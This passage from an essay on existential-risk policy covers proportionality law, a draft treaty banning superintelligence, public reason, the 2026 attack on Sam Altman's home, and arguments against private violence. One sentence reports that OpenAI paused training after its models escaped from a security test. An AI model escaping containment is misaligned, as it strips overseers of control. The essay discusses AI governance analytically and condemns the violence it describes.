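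Most of the work therefore falls to the fourth step. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that the risk of extinction is 1% this century and the policy removes a hundredth of it, or one in a million per year. If every country adopts the law, a country of ten million people can expect to save ten of its own residents a year. Suppose that it normally spends up to $10 million to save a life, for instance on safer roads:

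| | Expected lives saved a year | Benefit | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order checks | 9.9 | $99 million | $15 million |
| Licences added to the checks | 0.1 | $1 million | $5 million |

The checks are clearly worth having, but the licences are not. Someone who assessed them only as a package would see a $100 million benefit at a cost of $20 million and approve both. The figures are invented, and a court would also consider penalties, privacy and whether a scientist could appeal against losing a licence. But the example shows that a court can assess a precaution against an unlikely extinction as it would any other safety law.

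### Putting 10¹⁶ lives on the scale

If the court counts 10¹⁶ future lives instead of ten million residents, the law saves an expected ten billion lives a year. The licences alone save about a hundred million, so they easily pass the fourth step. Closing every private laboratory or imprisoning a biologist who refused to register would also pass, so the fourth step can't restrain a government once the court weighs a number that large.

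European judges have a legal reason not to count future lives when they review emergency measures. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland*, a 2024 climate policy case, the European Court of Human Rights said that states owe their Convention duties to people now alive and within their jurisdiction, though it noted that future generations would bear a growing burden. A government may therefore consider the far future when it chooses policies, but it can't treat people in the year 3000 as holders of Convention rights.

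Judges also rarely add up lives. The German legal theorist Robert Alexy described what they do as ranking. He scored the importance of an aim and the seriousness of an interference as 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious). He scored the evidence for each as 1 if reliable, ½ if plausible and ¼ if merely not evidently false. If the principles at stake are otherwise equally weighty, the strength of the case for a measure is

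(importance of the aim × its evidence) ÷ (seriousness of the interference × its evidence)

A result above 1 favours the measure. Preventing extinction scores 4, and the evidence that order checks would help is plausible, which scores ½. The checks interfere only lightly with research, which scores 1, so their result is (4 × ½) ÷ (1 × 1) = 2, and they pass. Detaining innocent people is a serious interference, which scores 4, so the result for detention is (4 × ½) ÷ (4 × 1) = ½, and it fails. Even with perfect evidence, detention would only reach a tie, which Alexy would leave to the legislature.

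Courts don't calculate these scores, and Alexy allowed for finer scales. On his scale, as with capped utility, making a serious disaster a million times worse adds nothing to its weight. Someone who believes in astronomical stakes will consider this a plain mistake. The scale is still a fair description of how judges write, and it explains why a very large number would impress them less than good evidence.

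The strongest protections don't depend on the scale of the threat. Judges have refused to weigh that threat against the bans on torture, detention outside the permitted grounds and killing airline passengers, although a state with a valid derogation may be able to justify such detention.

### Danger without a date

Measures harsher than DNA screening, such as detention without charge, would need a derogation, and the requirement of imminence would be hard to meet. A 1% risk over a century is roughly one in 10,000 per year. Under the UN Economic and Social Council's text, a state may not impose emergency measures merely because of "an apprehension of potential danger". A government could cite the 2009 ruling on terrorism suspects, since an engineered virus could also appear without warning. But in 2001 Britain had evidence of planned attacks by a known organisation. Extinction forecasts usually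 concern attackers or accidents that nobody has identified, and forecasters' estimates of the probability differ by a factor of six or more.

Critics say that waiting for an imminent danger can mean acting too late. If infections double every three days, a government that waits a month for better evidence will face about a thousand times as many cases. The objection is a good one, but states can meet much of it by acting early under ordinary law. Without suspending any rights, they can stockpile vaccines, inspect laboratories, screen DNA orders and write quarantine rules in advance. The imminence rule blocks early action only when nothing short of a derogation would work. Bostrom's easy nukes scenario could be such a case, because governments might have to spend years building a surveillance system before anyone had made a bomb. Defenders of the rule have to accept the risk of acting too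 late in such cases, in exchange for protection against governments that invent or exaggerate distant dangers.

It is equally hard to decide how long an emergency can last. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that terrorism in Northern Ireland was an emergency in rulings from 1978 to 2001. Stuart Wallace argued in *Derogations from the European Convention on Human Rights* that states misuse Article 15 for long, entrenched emergencies. According to the Court, judges should apply the test more strictly as a danger declines, but that doesn't help when the risk is the same every year. Officials can cite a quiet decade as evidence that the measures are working, and a near miss as evidence that they are too weak. An expiry date at least makes a legislature vote again. Britain's detention law needed renewal every year and would have lapsed after five, but parliament kept renewing it until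 the courts intervened.

Critics also accuse the European Court of deferring too much to states. It leaves them a "wide margin of appreciation", or room to make their own judgements, because national officials are closer to events. European judges or commissioners have denied that an emergency existed in only a few cases, including the Greek Case and a 2021 ruling against Armenia, which had declared an emergency over protests after an election.

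Courts have less reason to defer to a government about a global danger, since no government is especially well placed to judge the risk of human extinction, although some may have secret intelligence about it. But judges are not expert forecasters either, and wrongly striking down a vital precaution could lead to many deaths. The terrorism case suggests that judges can sensibly accept a government's estimate of the danger and still require it to explain why the measure takes the form it does.

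### The duty to protect life

Human rights law also requires governments to act. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people in the slum beside it. An expert report had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the European Court held that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to protect the residents. A state that ignored clear warnings about a dangerous laboratory might be liable for the same reason.

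The duty to protect life helps to justify precautions, but it doesn't give a government new powers. Turkey could have saved the residents without restricting anyone's liberty, by installing a system to vent the gas. The German Federal Constitutional Court rejected the argument that the duty to protect people on the ground justified killing the passengers on the hijacked plane. A state may use only the means its constitution permits, and it owes the same duty to the people it would sacrifice.

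In *Endangering humanity* (2017), the political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposed using criminal law as well, through a new international crime of "postericide". People would commit it by acting systematically, whether intentionally or recklessly, in a way "fit to bring about near human extinction", even if the catastrophe never happened. Her proposal would protect both present and future people. It also avoids the main objection to mass detention, because it would punish people for what they had done rather than for resembling a plotter.

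The hard part would be deciding what "fit to" means. If a one-in-10,000 chance of near extinction were enough, prosecutors might pursue some virus researchers whose work also saves lives. If the chance had to be 50%, they would almost always act too late. The Human Rights Committee says that even an emergency cannot suspend the requirement that criminal law be clear and precise, so judges could not set the threshold case by case after the fact.

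A criminal penalty might deter company directors and ministers, who have careers to lose, but it would do little to stop the people Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", who would attack even if they expected to suffer for it. An international court would also need the power to arrest suspects, and China, India, Russia and the United States have not joined the International Criminal Court.

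## An enforced international ban on superintelligence

A worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task, would need a way to stop countries that refuse to take part. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who first described Pascal's mugging, proposed such a ban in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay TIME published in March 2023. He wanted governments to shut down the large computer clusters that train the most powerful AI, cap the computing power anyone may use for training, and lower the cap over the years, with no exemptions for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he wrote, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

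*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* also argues that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader described the proposal as a treaty "with teeth". Another objected that it went considerably further, because it would mean attacking countries whether or not they had signed. The text does extend enforcement to non-signatories, which, unlike signatories, would not have agreed to the penalties.

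In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. If they are right, the case for a ban does not depend on tiny probabilities of catastrophe or on the value of future lives, because building superintelligence this way would kill everyone now alive.

### Limits on chips, training and research

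The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a complete draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its researchers thought that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt lasting decades if necessary. The draft limits the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train an AI:

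| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors from the United States and China must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with a few possible exceptions such as medical technology |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the maximum, so the ban would cover training that companies had already done. Anyone who owned more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so a hidden cluster of that size would need two years to reach the limit:

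10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds

Better algorithms would soon make this rule ineffective. They have cut the operations needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. After four more years at that pace, the same AI would take 1/81 as many operations, and the 16 chips could train it in nine days.

The draft therefore also restricts research into more capable general-purpose AI, more efficient chips and methods of training AI across scattered sites. Governments would punish people who did prohibited research. Inspectors could interview researchers, monitor where they worked and station auditors inside some organisations. The institute estimated that the top AI companies had roughly 5,000 researchers.

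Enforcement would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member could sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre, even in a country that had never joined. The force would have to be necessary and proportionate, and could not aim at conquest or regime change. The other members would promise not to retaliate. Unauthorised training beyond the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

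The United States and China would initially make up the governing council, and each would have a veto. Together they could amend the treaty without any other member's consent. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment, and other countries could still attack it if it resumed the banned work.

The draft mostly leaves people free to use existing AI. In August 2025 the institute's researchers did not think it was obvious that existing models could substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that once models could do so, governments would also have to control their use, which would be more invasive.

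### Companies that want limits on themselves

That problem may be close. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it opened by noting that those companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask for a halt. The tools were for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

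Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that, according to chief executive Sam Altman, OpenAI had paused its own training because its models escaped from a security test that month. A company can do this without any law, but its rivals will overtake it if it stays paused for long. Like Hardin's herdsman, each company loses by holding back alone. The letter's signatories come close to asking for what Hardin called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", although they can't agree on behalf of developers elsewhere.

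Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has outlined a law that would require frontier AI companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block a risky training run, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause. The White House accord of September 2026 consists of voluntary commitments.

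| Measure | Who would have to comply | What happens to those who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal | Everyone, in every country | Air strikes on data centres |
| The institute's draft treaty | Owners of chips, AI researchers and all states | Legal penalties at home, and sanctions or force abroad |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nobody yet | Nothing |
| Amodei's outline | Frontier AI companies | The government can block their training |
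| White House accord | Companies that signed | They have broken a promise |

### Which reasons every citizen could accept

Public reason is the requirement that coercion be justified by reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. In the best-known version, developed by the American philosopher John Rawls, reasonable citizens want to cooperate on fair terms and accept that thoughtful people will go on disagreeing about religion and philosophy. Under this requirement, a Catholic majority could not justify outlawing divorce by saying that the Church forbids it, since that reason has no force for anyone outside the Church.

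Rawls applied the requirement mainly to constitutional rights and questions of basic justice, and left issues such as national parks and museum funding to ordinary voting. The philosopher Jonathan Quong later extended it to all laws. The difference hardly matters for the draft treaty, because a ban on publishing some kinds of research restricts a basic liberty, but it matters more for a tax that funds safety research.

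The arguments for a ban rest on premises that differ greatly in how many people could accept them:

| Premise | What a citizen would have to believe | A public reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence may kill people now alive | Their lives matter, and there is evidence of danger | Yes, if others can examine the evidence |
| A disaster would leave later generations worse off | We owe something to people who will exist | Yes, in a modest form |
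| Extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ happy lives | Adding happy people makes the world better | No |
| 10⁵² digital minds could exist | The same, and computers could host minds whose welfare counts | No |

Even if the premises about 10¹⁶ and 10⁵² lives are true, public reason excludes them from the case for coercion, because a citizen can reasonably reject the total view or doubt that a computer could be conscious.

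Opinion on this can change. In a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, only 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone, a comparison close to Parfit's original question. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. But majority support doesn't make a premise a public reason, just as it doesn't make a religious doctrine one.

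### Whether a disputed probability can be a public reason

Even the premise about people now alive depends on forecasts that differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Rawls wanted political arguments about basic rights to rely on widely accepted facts and uncontroversial science. Porter and Gibbons applied his theory to existential risk in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*. They treated nuclear war and engineered pandemics as uncontroversial dangers, but listed misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, as a disputed one. On a strict reading of Rawls, therefore, a government could not use a 10% forecast of extinction to justify a ban.

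That seems too strict, because it would have stopped governments from acting on many dangers while scientists still disagreed about them, which is often when action is cheapest.

Quong drew a more useful distinction between two kinds of disagreement. In a foundational disagreement, the two sides share no premise from which to argue, as when they disagree about what God commands. In the second kind, people share values and standards of evidence but reach different conclusions. Quong thought a state could legitimately take a side in the second kind, provided its reasons were public. A person who puts the risk from AI at 10% and one who puts it at 0.1% both want to stay alive and can examine the same experiments, so their dispute is mostly of the second kind.

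But Quong's distinction helps only if the forecaster gives reasons that others can check. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that a forecaster's word is not an explanation, and public reason supports them on this point. Carlsmith divided his estimate into steps, which gives a sceptic something to dispute. A company insider who offers only a figure of 10% is asking for trust, as a priest does, even if the insider is more likely to be right.

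Defenders of a ban can also appeal to the disagreement itself. It is uncontroversial that many informed people think AI might kill everyone and that nobody has shown them to be wrong. This is a good public reason for inspections and outside tests. It is weaker support for a ban lasting decades, because the same argument could be used to stop any technology that enough experts feared.

### Catastrophe prevention without longtermism

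Governments can do a lot without settling these disputes. Shulman and Thornley argued in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophe. They estimated that a package of US measures, including vaccine research, early detection of new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research, would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assumed it would lower the risk of a disaster killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

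Since such a disaster would kill at least five ninths of a world population of under nine billion, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. The US Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the value of saving a life is $7 million, and Shulman and Thornley discounted the benefit at 7% a year for a decade:

0.055% × 330 million people = 181,500 lives

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

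$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

About $517 billion of this would go to Americans already alive, so the package is worth funding even for people who don't care about later generations. Under less cautious assumptions, including a 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The cut of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement, and the underlying risk estimates come largely from Toby Ord, whose figures are higher than the superforecasters'. But the package would still break even with a cut of only 0.06 points. Part of the case rests on firmer evidence. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so lowering the yearly risk from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year.

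Shulman and Thornley contrasted this with a strong longtermist policy, which would accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. Such a policy might fund sealed underground colonies, delay useful technologies, and cut pensions and medical care. They called it "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt and maintain it. This is mainly a prediction about voters, which differs from the test of public reason. After a few cities had been destroyed, voters might strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter, but that support would not give the prisoners a reason to accept the policy.

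Shulman and Thornley also argued that longtermists would lose little by settling for the cheaper policy, because each further measure achieves less. Suppose the risk of a pandemic that ends civilisation is 1%, and safer research halves it to 0.5%. Detecting outbreaks early would also have cut the original risk by half a percentage point, but now it cuts the remaining risk by only a quarter of a point. Yudkowsky would deny that this applies to AI. If every superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, a few more grants for safety research would achieve almost nothing, and only a halt to development would prevent the catastrophe.

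The same method can test a ban. Suppose it would halve the risk of extinction from AI over ten years and cost the United States 1% of its output each year, or about $3 trillion in all:

| Ten-year risk of extinction from AI | Cut in risk | Benefit to Americans |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Hubinger) | 5 percentage points | $59 trillion |
| 0.05% (superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100, spread evenly) | 0.025 percentage points | $0.3 trillion |

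The ban easily passes a cost-benefit test on Hubinger's estimate but fails on the superforecasters'. The larger figure is very rough because the method works best for small changes in risk. Still, the table shows that cost-benefit analysis supports the ban much less securely than it supports the $400 billion package.

### Bombing a country that never signed

Legitimacy is a government's right to rule. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) thought legitimacy conflicts with longtermism more sharply than justice, equality or freedom does. They described three common accounts, which base legitimacy on the consent of the governed, a fair democratic procedure, or justification to all reasonable people under the government's rule. Americans could vote for politicians who supported the draft treaty, but citizens of a country that stayed out would have neither consented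 nor voted. The coalition's power over them could therefore be legitimate only under the third account.

Defenders of enforcement can answer that self-defence does not require the attacker's consent, and the draft invokes the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. But a data centre is a less obvious threat than an attacker with a gun, because it is dangerous only if the forecasts about superintelligence are right. The other country's leaders may sincerely believe they are building a tool for curing disease.

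Yudkowsky's willingness to risk nuclear war makes the quality of the forecast even more important. Suppose an air strike has a 1% chance of starting a war that kills half of humanity. The expected toll is 40 million deaths, so if we count only people now alive, the strike is worth it only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.5 percentage points.

Nuclear war also threatens future lives, so the strike must lower the risk from AI by more than the one in 250 million that seems to be enough with 10¹⁶ future lives at stake. Shulman and Thornley cite Ord's estimates of a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war this century and a 0.1% chance of one that destroys humanity's potential, which imply that one full-scale war in 50 is an existential catastrophe. A 1% chance of war then carries an existential risk of one in 5,000, and the strike must lower the risk from AI by more than that. Counting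 future lives still lowers the required reduction from 0.5 percentage points to about 0.02, but public reason would not allow a government to use the lower threshold.

A longtermist could try to make the stakes part of what determines legitimacy, by extending Mittiga's argument about climate emergencies to every threat to humanity's future. Schmidt and Barrett replied that few theorists think a state can gain legitimacy by doing enough good, though most think it can lose legitimacy by acting very badly. They also warned that a permanent state of emergency could entrench bad values or a totalitarian government. That warning is relevant to the draft treaty because it has no expiry date, although its drafters intend the restrictions to end once superintelligence is safe to build.

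The argument from freedom is less one-sided. On the republican theory that Schmidt and Barrett describe, one party dominates another by having uncontrolled power to interfere, even if it never uses that power. A two-member council that could rewrite the rules for every other country would dominate them even before it ordered an inspection. But the institute argued that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. Those people would dominate everyone else far more completely. A republican therefore has reason to want limits on AI companies, but also more countries on the council and courts that could overrule it. The draft allows the council to expand but doesn't require it.

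### Whether people choosing fair rules would insist on democracy

Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own wealth, talents, beliefs or generation. He called this situation the original position, and thought the parties in it would insist on an equal right to vote. Porter and Gibbons argued that the danger of extinction gives the parties a reason not to insist on this right. The parties must choose principles that they would want all earlier generations to have followed, and nobody would want their ancestors to have been careless with humanity's survival.

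According to Porter and Gibbons, three weaknesses make democracies bad at preventing rare and distant disasters. Voters know little about policy, because learning about it takes effort and one vote hardly ever matters. They can also hold irrational political beliefs with little consequence for themselves, and politicians favour benefits that arrive before the next election. Porter and Gibbons did not claim to know that another system would do better. They compared the parties to a gambler who sees a colt with three legs in casts and has reason to doubt that it will win every race, even though he hasn't inspected the other horses.

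Porter and Gibbons concluded that justice should permit experiments with some undemocratic governments, such as one with a legislature chosen by lot or one that gives better-informed citizens more power, as long as they respect every other basic liberty. They said their argument gives a significant but not decisive reason to permit these experiments, and left open whether the value of political equality outweighs it.

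The argument shows that democracy may not be the safest system, but the same is true of every alternative. Schmidt and Barrett cite one attempt to measure how well governments serve long-run goals, which found a strong positive correlation with democracy. Porter and Gibbons reply that existing autocracies are a poor guide to untried liberal systems. This is a fair point, but it leaves the parties weighing a known loss of political equality against an unknown gain in safety.

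The experiments would also be hard to judge, since nobody can wait for an extinction to find out which government prevents it. If an experiment went badly, citizens who had lost the right to vote could not vote to end it. Porter and Gibbons themselves count permanent oppression as an existential catastrophe, so the parties would have to weigh that danger too. Small local experiments with a fixed end date would avoid much of the problem.

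Their argument gives little support to a council run by the United States and China. China's government does not respect the other liberties they would keep, and their argument did not rely on the danger from misaligned AI.

### People who cannot answer and people who refuse

Longtermists can object that public reason leaves out almost everyone with an interest in the outcome, since people not yet born can't accept or reject anything. Rawls's theory partly meets this objection. Because the parties in the original position don't know which generation they belong to, they have to protect later generations from ruined institutions and reckless risks. But as Porter and Gibbons note, the parties represent an actual generation, not every possible person. Public reason can therefore protect the interests of people who will live, but it gives no weight to the lives that extinction would prevent.

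Some philosophers want governments to justify themselves to future people directly. Tyler John argued that present governments stand in the same relation to future people as to their own citizens, whether that relation is coercion or domination. Ludvig Beckman replied that a government can't rule people who are free to repeal its laws. His reply works well for a research ban, since later generations could lift it, but they couldn't undo a catastrophe.

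Not counting possible people matters most for projects that do little for anyone alive today, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley would fund these according to what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. An average of $5 a year per American would raise $1.65 billion annually. Rawls could leave such a tax to an ordinary vote, but Quong would still ask for reasons that a citizen with no interest in the far future could accept.

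The opposite complaint, that public reason lets any sceptic veto a measure that might save everyone, may apply to the philosopher Gerald Gaus's version but not to Rawls's or Quong's. On Rawls's and Quong's versions, a sceptic who thinks the risk is 0.1% can accept that preventing deaths is a good reason for a law and still vote against it, just as a driver can accept safety as a good reason for a speed limit he considers too low. Gaus required that each reasonable person have sufficient reason, by their own values, to prefer the law to having no law on the matter. A sceptical AI researcher who would lose a career might therefore block a ban for everyone.

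That version is hard to accept when the sceptic's freedom endangers other people. If a company trains a superintelligence, people who fear it cannot veto the risk to their own lives. Someone must live with either a restriction or a danger they didn't agree to, so treating the freedom to build as the default already favours the builders.

A government can still make the restriction easier for sceptics to accept. If the danger proved imaginary, Amodei's proposed waiting period would have delayed a company by two or three months, while the draft treaty could have ended a researcher's career. The institute suggested lifting its restrictions after scientists had spent years solving the problems of controlling AI, but that condition assumes that the problems are real. A sceptic could more reasonably accept a ban that would also lapse if agreed tests kept failing to find the predicted dangers. The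 draft provides for a review every three years, but only the council could change the rules afterwards, and either the United States or China could block a change.

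## Private violence and rule-breaking to save humanity

Governments would impose all the restrictions in the draft treaty. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, and who thinks no government will act in time, might ask whether private citizens may break the law to stop it. Few theories of legitimacy would permit this. But consequentialists judge acts only by their results, so legal authority matters to them only for its effects, and they need a different reason to reject private lawbreaking.

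### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set a gate on fire but injured nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, the same day. Investigators allege that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill anyone inside, as Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) reported in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*.

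Federal prosecutors charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives. The state charges include attempted murder and attempted arson, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). He pleaded not guilty to both in May. The state charges carry penalties from 19 years to life, according to Rodriguez's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026).

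His lawyer called the case "a property crime at best" and said in July that the defendant had been suffering from acute psychosis. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that a judge had scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

The federal complaint alleges that Moreno-Gama wrote a document that warned of "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman. The writer said he had to lead by example if he was going to urge others to kill. The passages that Lozano and Oyekanmi quoted don't mention future generations. This single case is poor evidence of how a moral theory affects the people who believe it, because the defendant denies the charges and may have been psychotic.

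Groups that campaign against AI risks condemned the attack at once. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) called it "despicable and utterly indefensible." About two years earlier, the suspect had joined the public chat server of PauseAI, which wants governments to halt the development of advanced AI, and he had posted 34 messages there. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) said that he had no role in the group and that moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. Fortune (2026) quoted a December 2025 post linked to him: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

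Some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). PauseAI replied that a peaceful movement gives frightened people something useful to do, and that without one they would act alone with nobody urging restraint. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* argued that people who believe they can control AI companies through votes and laws are less likely to turn violent, and that OpenAI had lobbied against such laws. Both claims are plausible, but neither side offered data on whether public warnings about extinction cause more violence than organised protest prevents.

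### Blockades and hunger strikes

Some of the movement's most drastic protests put only the protesters at risk. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, lived on vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days during a protest aimed at Anthropic (UnHerd, 2026). On 23 November 2026, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began posting daily updates from another hunger strike outside the company's headquarters. He wanted Anthropic to stop developing AI and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue lobbying for a treaty, according to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026). He was still fasting on 2 December.

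A blockade restricts other people, if only for a few hours, while a hunger strike only puts moral pressure on a company. Members of Stop AI chained the doors of OpenAI's offices and refused to leave, and in August 2026 one of them, a 69-year-old retired teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, went to jail for it. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) gave her sentence as seven days, while Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) gave it as 14. The Israeli news site ynet reported in *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) that the jury was not persuaded that the danger she feared justified breaking the law.

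People also break the law over AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. That same month, police arrested 13 people who had occupied the lobby of OpenAI's office building in Washington. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* that their complaints were about jobs, drinking water and money in politics.

In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) described a gap between the movement's urgency and its openness to drastic measures. The campaigners could believe their own forecasts and still think that violence would make matters worse, though a sceptic might conclude that they don't really believe the forecasts.

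### Why violence would not stop AI

After the attack, Yudkowsky defended that second position in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He argued that a ban on superintelligence has to work everywhere because a machine built in Iceland could kill people on the other side of the world. If one executive resigned or one company collapsed, others would buy the chips and hire the researchers. He added that stopping 5% of AI research would only delay the same deaths, whereas blocking one coal-fired power station would slightly reduce global warming.

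He compared private violence to killing puppies because your child has cancer. Killing puppies doesn't cure cancer, whether you are 10% or 99.9% sure of the diagnosis. One commenter objected that puppies have nothing to do with cancer, while a chief executive has some influence on AI, so an attacker may believe that the attack will delay a catastrophe. That is a fair criticism of the analogy, but the attacker would still have to explain why nobody would replace the executive.

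Yudkowsky also cited evidence that nonviolent movements succeed more often. In the best-known study, the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that about 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Those campaigns sought independence or a new government, so their results may be a poor guide to winning a treaty. Movements may also turn to violence because they are already losing, which could explain part of the difference. Another commenter, who had reviewed research on protests, was 80% confident that violent ones don't work but only 40% confident that they backfire.

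The blogger thezvi went further in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, arguing that violence would be immoral even if it worked. Yudkowsky did not deny this. He chose the practical argument, that violence would not work, because it should persuade even readers who doubt that campaigners have any morals. But that argument is less persuasive to someone who has become convinced that violence would work.

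### Rules for people who miscalculate

Consequentialists have an older answer for that person. John Stuart Mill compared moral rules to the nautical almanac, which gives sailors astronomical calculations already worked out. He argued that people have learned from long experience that murder and theft do harm, so they needn't work it out again whenever they feel tempted. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), likewise thought that a utilitarian should usually follow established morality, although he allowed exceptions.

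R. M. Hare distinguished two levels of thought in *Moral Thinking* (1981). People thinking at the intuitive level follow simple principles and feel guilty when they break them. At the critical level, they work out which principles are best to have. Hare imagined an archangel with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, who could work out the right act every time. Ordinary people need the intuitive level, especially when they are frightened, angry or short of time.

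Peter Railton extended the idea to character in a 1984 article. In his example, Juan makes an extra trip to see his wife, who is feeling low, although donating the fare to charity would do more good. A consequentialist can still approve of the kind of husband Juan is, because people who love each other without calculating may do more good over their lives than people who calculate the good of every visit.

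In what Railton called sophisticated consequentialism, outcomes decide what is right, but good outcomes come from firm rules and dispositions rather than case-by-case calculation. On this view, it is better to become someone who wouldn't seriously consider killing for a cause.

In his 2008 essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)", Yudkowsky argued that humans, whose minds are "running on corrupted hardware", should keep certain rules even when they seem to have a good argument for breaking them. His reasoning applies particularly to people who want to save the world. Evolution may have favoured people who sincerely believed that they should seize power for the good of the tribe, and who then used it for themselves. So when people feel that they have found the rare case where breaking the rules would help everyone, that feeling is weak evidence that they have.

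Some invented numbers illustrate how weak the evidence is. Suppose that people consider committing a serious crime for humanity's sake in a million cases, and that it would really help in 100 of them. Suppose also that they become convinced in 90% of the cases where it would help and in 1% of the others. Then 90 people are convinced and right, and 9,999 are convinced and wrong, so the chance that a convinced person is right is

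90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

Someone who believes in astronomical stakes might happily act on a 0.9% chance of saving 10¹⁶ lives. But a mistaken crime can also endanger those lives, for instance by discrediting people who are close to winning a treaty. Let c be the chance of being right, g the fall in extinction risk if the person is right, and h the rise in that risk if not. With N future lives at stake, the crime has a positive expected value only if

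c × g × N > (1 − c) × h × N

N cancels out, as it did when universal surveillance threatened to create a permanent tyranny, so higher stakes don't strengthen the case for rule-breaking. If c is 0.9%, g has to be about 110 times as large as h to justify it, however large N is. But if a mistake would leave humanity's chances of survival unchanged, h is zero, and a larger N does strengthen the case.

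### The most mistaken person decides

A group of careful, well-meaning people can still produce a reckless act when each of them can act alone and they disagree about whether the act would do good. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper.

Suppose that 20 people are considering a harmful act, and that each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it good. The chance that at least one of them acts is

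1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Each person judges correctly 95% of the time, but the act still happens in nearly two-thirds of cases because only one person has to get it wrong. With 100 people, the chance rises to more than 99%.

Bostrom and his co-authors recommended a principle of conformity, under which people in this position give weight to the group's judgement before acting alone. If the 20 people acted only when at least 11 agreed, and their errors were independent, the chance of the harmful act would fall below one in a billion. But members of one movement read the same essays and trust the same forecasts, so they may all be wrong for the same reason. If their errors always coincided, a vote would leave the chance at 5%.

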